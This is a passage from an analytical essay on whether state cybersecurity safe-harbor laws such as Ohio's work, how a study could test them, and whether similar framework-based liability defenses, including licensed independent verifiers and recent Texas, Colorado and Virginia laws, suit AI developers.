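Hackett suggested that the law "might be discouraging some parties" from suing, as Government Technology put it, but he could not point to examples of the frivolous data breach suits he wanted it to prevent. Curtiss calls this effect "likely," but cites the same article and no new evidence. The suits described above show that people still sue over breaches in Ohio, but not whether there would have been more suits without the law. To find that out, someone would have to compare the number of suits per breach in Ohio and in similar states,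 before and after 2018.

### Whether businesses improved their security

A safe harbor could improve security even if no company ever used it in court, because businesses might adopt a framework after their lawyers or insurers told them about the defense. *Promoting Better Cybersecurity* (2019), by Dennis Hirsch, Keir Lamont and Brian Ray, predicted a similar effect and called Ohio's law a "modest but meaningful incentive." Ray had advised on the law, so he knew it well but was not a neutral judge of it. The paper also made its prediction within about a year of the law taking effect, too early for much evidence either way.

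"Modest" seems right for most companies. Suppose a business has a 2 percent chance each year of a breach that leads to a lawsuit, and would expect to pay $3 million on the negligence claims. If a qualifying program raises its chance of defeating those claims by 50 percentage points, the safe harbor is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $3 million, or $30,000 a year. That could persuade a business that was already close to adopting a framework, but not one that would need to spend another $200,000 a year and saw no other benefit. A company that already followed a framework would get the protection without changing anything.

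The same white paper, as quoted by Curtiss, warned that the law might "create an incentive for both sides to forum shop," or choose a court for the advantage its law gives. ZwillGen explains that Ohio's defense applies to tort claims brought under Ohio law or in Ohio courts. When a breach affects customers in several states, their lawyers have a reason to sue elsewhere under another state's law, while the company has a reason to steer the case to Ohio. The two sides could spend a lot on that dispute before reaching the question of security. There is no evidence of how often this happens, and the CBIZ and Bon Secours plaintiffs ended up in Ohio despite the incentive to sue elsewhere.

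Officials and supporters have given impressions but no measurements. Connecticut senator Joan Hartley told Government Technology that her state's law, and the work of drafting it, had drawn companies' attention to cybersecurity. Sager, who favors these laws, said it was unclear how many companies were trying to improve their security because of them. Curtiss thinks Connecticut's six-month deadline for adopting a revised framework might discourage small organizations from trying at all.

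Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis came closer to measuring behavior by drawing on a survey of organizations in Indiana. Indiana had no safe harbor of this kind, so the answers only describe what organizations do without one. They are a potentially useful baseline because Indiana borders Ohio. Researchers could have checked whether Ohio's businesses adopted frameworks faster by asking businesses in both states the same questions before 2018 and again a few years later, but a single survey in one state can't show this. Respondents may also describe their security as better than it is.

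### What a proper test looks like

No known study compares breaches, security spending or insurance premiums before and after a state adopted a safe harbor. Researchers have studied breach notification laws this way, which require a company to tell people when it loses their data. These laws are meant to improve security through the cost and embarrassment of disclosure and, unlike safe harbors, don't protect companies from lawsuits.

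Every state passed a breach notification law between 2002 and 2018. Because the dates differed, Paul Vaaler and Brad Greenwood could compare how breaches changed in states that had just adopted a law with how they changed over the same period in states that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. Their paper, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches.

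Comparing states with and without a law matters because cybercrime changes everywhere at once. Suppose that yearly breaches rise from 20 to 24 per 1,000 businesses after a state passes a law, while breaches in similar states without the law rise from 20 to 27. The law may have prevented three breaches per 1,000 businesses, even though breaches rose. This conclusion assumes that breaches would have risen equally in both groups without the law. The assumption is more credible if researchers find that breach rates in the two groups moved together in earlier years.

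Insurance premiums in states with safe harbors also need to be compared with premiums in other states. Cyber insurance became much more expensive across the United States in 2021, the year Utah and Connecticut passed their laws, so someone who looked only at those two states might conclude that safe harbors raise premiums.

A study of safe harbors would be harder to do than Vaaler and Greenwood's. Only a few states have passed laws like Ohio's, so one unusual year in one state could distort the result. It would also be hard to separate businesses that have the defense from those that don't, because a Texas retailer might use Ohio's defense if a customer sued it in Ohio, while an Ohio retailer might be unable to use it in a case in Texas.

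Comparing companies that follow a framework with companies that don't would not show whether the safe harbor reduces breaches, because careful companies are more likely to adopt a framework. They might have fewer breaches even if the safe harbor had no influence on them. Breach counts may also rise when a company improves its monitoring, because it discovers intrusions it would once have missed. A good study would therefore also look at what companies did, such as how quickly they installed critical patches.

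Vaaler and Greenwood's result shows that a law can give companies a plausible reason to improve their security without measurably reducing breaches. It does not show that safe harbors fail, because rewarding good security may work even though forced disclosure did not.

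## How the laws are used in AI liability design, and whether the comparison holds

AI policy proposals now draw on the state cybersecurity laws, although there is no proof that the laws work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for insuring AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little human supervision. Insurers fear legal uncertainty because a single court ruling can change what all their policyholders owe. The paper suggests that a legislature could reduce this uncertainty by writing a standard into law, giving an affirmative defense to defendants who show "certification against a recognized standard." It cites the Ohio, Utah and Connecticut statutes as examples.

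That description doesn't quite fit any of the three state laws, because none requires a certificate and Connecticut's is not an affirmative defense. So a defense for certified AI products would go beyond what these states have tried.

Trout and colleagues also warn that a legislature taking this approach could lock in a standard that is premature, slow to change or easy to game. They describe a middle way in which governments license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that audit AI products against their own standards. The audits would be voluntary and the licenses revocable. A product that passed would earn its developer "a presumption of duty," which probably means a presumption that the developer met its duty of care.

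Some of the authors have a stake in this. Cristian Trout, the lead author, and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains the AI standard AIUC-1. Another works for Fathom, which promotes IVOs. The paper discloses the AIUC-1 conflict and lists the standard's drawbacks, but its warning about slow standards favors AIUC-1, which the company revises every quarter.

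An AI safe harbor can be modeled on something other than the state statutes. In *First, Do No Harm*, Pfeiffer (2023) based his proposal on security engineering, where developers have learned to build in protection from the start. Developers who prove they used current best practices against foreseeable harms would face reduced penalties and get time to fix the problem. The plan would not require licensing, standards or audits.

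### AI laws that resemble the cybersecurity laws

Several AI laws and bills have a similar design, but the enacted ones protect companies only from the state's own enforcer.

| Law or bill | Standard | Who checks | Protection | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2025 | NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework | The court | No liability for violations found by internal review | Attorney general |
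| Colorado, 2024 (since replaced) | A recognized AI risk framework | Attorney general, then the court | Affirmative defense | Attorney general |
| Colorado, 2026 | None | No one | None for following a framework | Not applicable |
| Virginia, 2026 | None; the law orders a study | No one yet | None | Not applicable |
| California SB 813, early 2025 text | The certifying body's own rules | Private bodies that the state designates | Affirmative defense | Injured people |
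| Federal RISE Act, 2025 text | Publication of technical documents | The court | Immunity for certain errors | Injured people |

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans, among other things, developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Only the attorney general can enforce these bans, and only after giving a company 60 days to fix the violation. The penalty for a violation that can't be fixed is $80,000 to $200,000.

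The act presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it followed a framework. This presumption has little effect because the bans on companies depend mostly on intent, and the chapter never sets out a duty of reasonable care. NIST's guidance matters only when a company discovers its own violation through an internal review. The company then escapes liability if it "substantially complies" with the guidance. A company that discovers the violation through red-teaming, or attacking its own system to find faults, escapes liability without following any framework. A person injured by an AI system can't sue under the act, and the developer can't use these defenses in an ordinary negligence suit.

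The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. A court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it had carried out its duties under the act. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the act also gave businesses an affirmative defense tied to a risk framework, which they had to prove to the attorney general. Neither protection affected other claims. Trout and colleagues compare this act with the cybersecurity statutes, but Colorado had already voted to replace it.

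Colorado's governor signed the replacement for the state's AI Act on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has no framework defense. Complying with it does not excuse a violation of any other law, and it leaves product liability law intact.

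Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defenses matters less than it seems, because the new duties are clearer. A business must, for example, explain an adverse decision to the consumer within 30 days. The point holds for safe harbors generally, since they help most where the underlying duty is vague. But it is much easier to write a precise rule about sending a notice than one about preventing a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice.

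Virginia came closest to licensing IVOs. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have had the state's information technology agency license them. Applicants would have had to define an acceptable level of each risk they planned to check and say how they would measure that risk. In February, a Senate committee's substitute reduced the bill to a study. The enacted law, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only requires a legislative commission to assess the idea and report by November 1, 2026.

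Fathom (2026) announced that Virginia was the first state to "advance" the IVO framework through legislation. Trout and colleagues cite that announcement in their account of licensed verifiers whose approval creates a legal presumption. But Virginia has not licensed any verifiers, and even the longer drafts of its bill did not protect developers from lawsuits.

The two bills that would limit private suits set different conditions for protection. SB 813 would have rewarded certification by an outside body. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their products and an error harms a client. Its main condition is disclosure rather than following a risk framework, so it is less similar to Ohio's law.

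The liability provisions of the Texas act, Colorado's new act and Virginia's law do not mention the cybersecurity statutes. This is weak evidence that legislators did not borrow from those statutes, because legislatures rarely credit other states in the text of a law. Still, the link is inferred from similar design, whereas Trout and colleagues make it explicitly.

### The argument from cybersecurity to AI

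The case for giving AI developers a defense like Ohio's depends on five premises:

1. A mature framework for managing AI risk exists.
2. Developers who follow it cause less harm.
3. A court can tell whether a developer followed it.
4. Its publisher updates it fast enough.
5. The losses that injured people would have to bear are tolerable.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It organizes AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, it is voluntary and sets no threshold for compliance. In 2024, NIST added a generative AI profile, which names risks, such as false output that sounds confident, and recommends safeguards.

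The AI framework has less practical knowledge behind it than the Cybersecurity Framework. A security officer can turn to detailed lists of controls, and much of the job is applying known fixes, but an AI developer has no patch that reliably stops a model from giving dangerous advice. The AI framework's age is a weak objection, because the Cybersecurity Framework was only four years old when Ohio passed its law and the AI framework is now nearly that old.

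*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls the AI framework a strong foundation but recommends that NIST strengthen it in six areas. For example, it recommends that developers record how they traded one risk against another, and why.

The best argument for relying on NIST's AI framework despite its immaturity is that courts will probably use it anyway, but this only supports using it as evidence, which is less than a safe harbor needs. Trout and colleagues observe that American courts rarely refer to ISO 27001, the international security standard, when they decide what reasonable cybersecurity is. Courts use NIST's cybersecurity framework instead, apparently because it is free and comes from the government. Trout and colleagues expect the same for AI, and Kierans and colleagues also think the AI framework could already carry weight in negligence cases. A jury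 can discount an immature framework when it is only evidence, but not when conformity is a complete defense.

### Whether following a framework reduces harm

No one has shown that the cybersecurity safe harbors reduced breaches, so they can't be cited as evidence that AI safe harbors would reduce harm. Companies can also comply formally with a framework while serious safety problems persist. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

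Trout and colleagues offer a more hopeful precedent. In 1894, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to address electrical fire hazards. A century later, it wrote a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code began to require them in 1999. Engineers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell roughly 27 percent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

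That is a comparison over time with no control group, and much else about houses and appliances changed in those 23 years. Still, a device that interrupts sparks probably prevents some fires. The precedent's weakness is that Underwriters Laboratories tests whether a product works, whereas NIST's AI framework recommends reliability testing but sets no score that a system must reach. The electrical example therefore supports performance standards, which Trout and colleagues compare to requiring a car to stop within a certain distance rather than merely to have brakes.

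### Who decides whether a developer conformed

Conformity could be even harder to judge in an AI case than in a data breach case. The developer may have changed the model several times since writing its risk assessment, and the business that deployed the model may have changed it too.

An IVO would do most of this work before anyone was hurt, leaving the court the simpler question of whether the product had a valid verification at the time. But the IVO would still have to make the hard judgment, and if developers choose and pay their own verifier, they have a reason to pick a lenient one. Virginia's drafters tried to address this by requiring IVOs to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry.

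They also required the state to revoke an IVO's license if a verified product caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent. This rule was probably too strict. Suppose an IVO has verified 200 products, and each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of causing such harm. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Even a careful IVO would probably face revocation, though the state could let it fix the problem first.

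If verification came with a safe harbor, the state would also have to decide how revocation affected the developers of the other 199 products. They might lose their protection through no fault of their own, or keep it based on verification by an IVO that the state no longer trusted. Virginia's drafters didn't have to choose because their bill offered no such protection.

### Whether the framework can keep up

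Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold during the one year that Ohio gives businesses to adopt a revised framework, and 512-fold over a three-year revision cycle. A safeguard that worked on an assistant answering questions may be inadequate for an agent that works alone for a day, although longer tasks do not mean proportionally greater danger.

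NIST revises its AI framework over several years, and ISO 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, probably has a five-year revision cycle. General language helps keep such guidance relevant between revisions. Advice to test a system for foreseeable misuse stays sound when the system changes, but it gives a developer little guidance on which tests to run or when to stop.

Texas's act requires compliance with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile and gives no grace period, so a company could fall out of compliance on the day NIST publishes a revision. A legislature could instead rely on a standard that a private body updates, such as AIUC-1. Its quarterly schedule is much closer to the pace of the technology, but the legislature would be letting a company with a commercial interest decide when developers escape liability.

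Virginia's committee draft of January 28 had a better compromise. An independent verification organization (IVO) could change its methods immediately if it notified the state, which then had 180 days to reject the change. If the state rejected it, the IVO would have to consider whether products it had already verified needed reassessment. That solves most of the speed problem but leaves some uncertainty for developers who relied on the rejected method.

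### Who bears the loss

Suppose thieves steal the data of 20,000 customers from a retailer whose security program conforms to a listed framework. The customers lose $2 million in total, an average of $100 each. If the retailer's defense succeeds, the customers bear that loss. A few victims of serious identity theft may lose far more, but most people can absorb a $100 loss, and it was the thieves who deliberately did wrong.

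Suppose a developer follows NIST's AI framework and releases a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug. Ten patients suffer permanent injuries, and each needs $1 million for care and lost earnings. Under the same kind of defense, they get nothing from the developer. Few of them can absorb a loss that large. No criminal caused the injuries, and the developer designed the product and decided when it was ready.

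When a fraudster uses an AI model to trick people, the developer's position is closer to the retailer's than in the chatbot case, and a legislature could limit a safe harbor to such misuse. Kierans and colleagues would object even to this limited safe harbor. They note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and they think AI companies should have similar responsibility.

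Defenders of a safe harbor can answer that negligence law already leaves some injured people without compensation. If the chatbot's developer took reasonable care, the patients would lose a negligence suit anyway. The safe harbor costs them $10 million only if the developer conformed to the framework but was still careless. This reply is strong when developers who conform have nearly always taken reasonable care, but much weaker when the framework doesn't tell them which safeguards work, because more of those who conform will have been careless.

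The reply also leaves out product liability, under which an injured person can sometimes win without proving carelessness. An AI law that covered all tort claims, as Ohio's does for data breaches, could also eliminate those claims, which Colorado's new act preserves.

Liability insurance wouldn't cover the losses that a safe harbor leaves uncompensated, because it pays only when the policyholder is liable. Those losses could also be large and simultaneous, because one defect could injure people through many products. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

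A legislature could instead limit how much a conforming developer pays. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the US nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it, and is meant to get victims paid quickly. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. The largest specialized AI policies that Trout and colleagues found cover $50 million. With a cap at that level, the ten patients could recover all their damages. If the same chatbot injured 1,000 people as badly, they would recover 5 percent of theirs.
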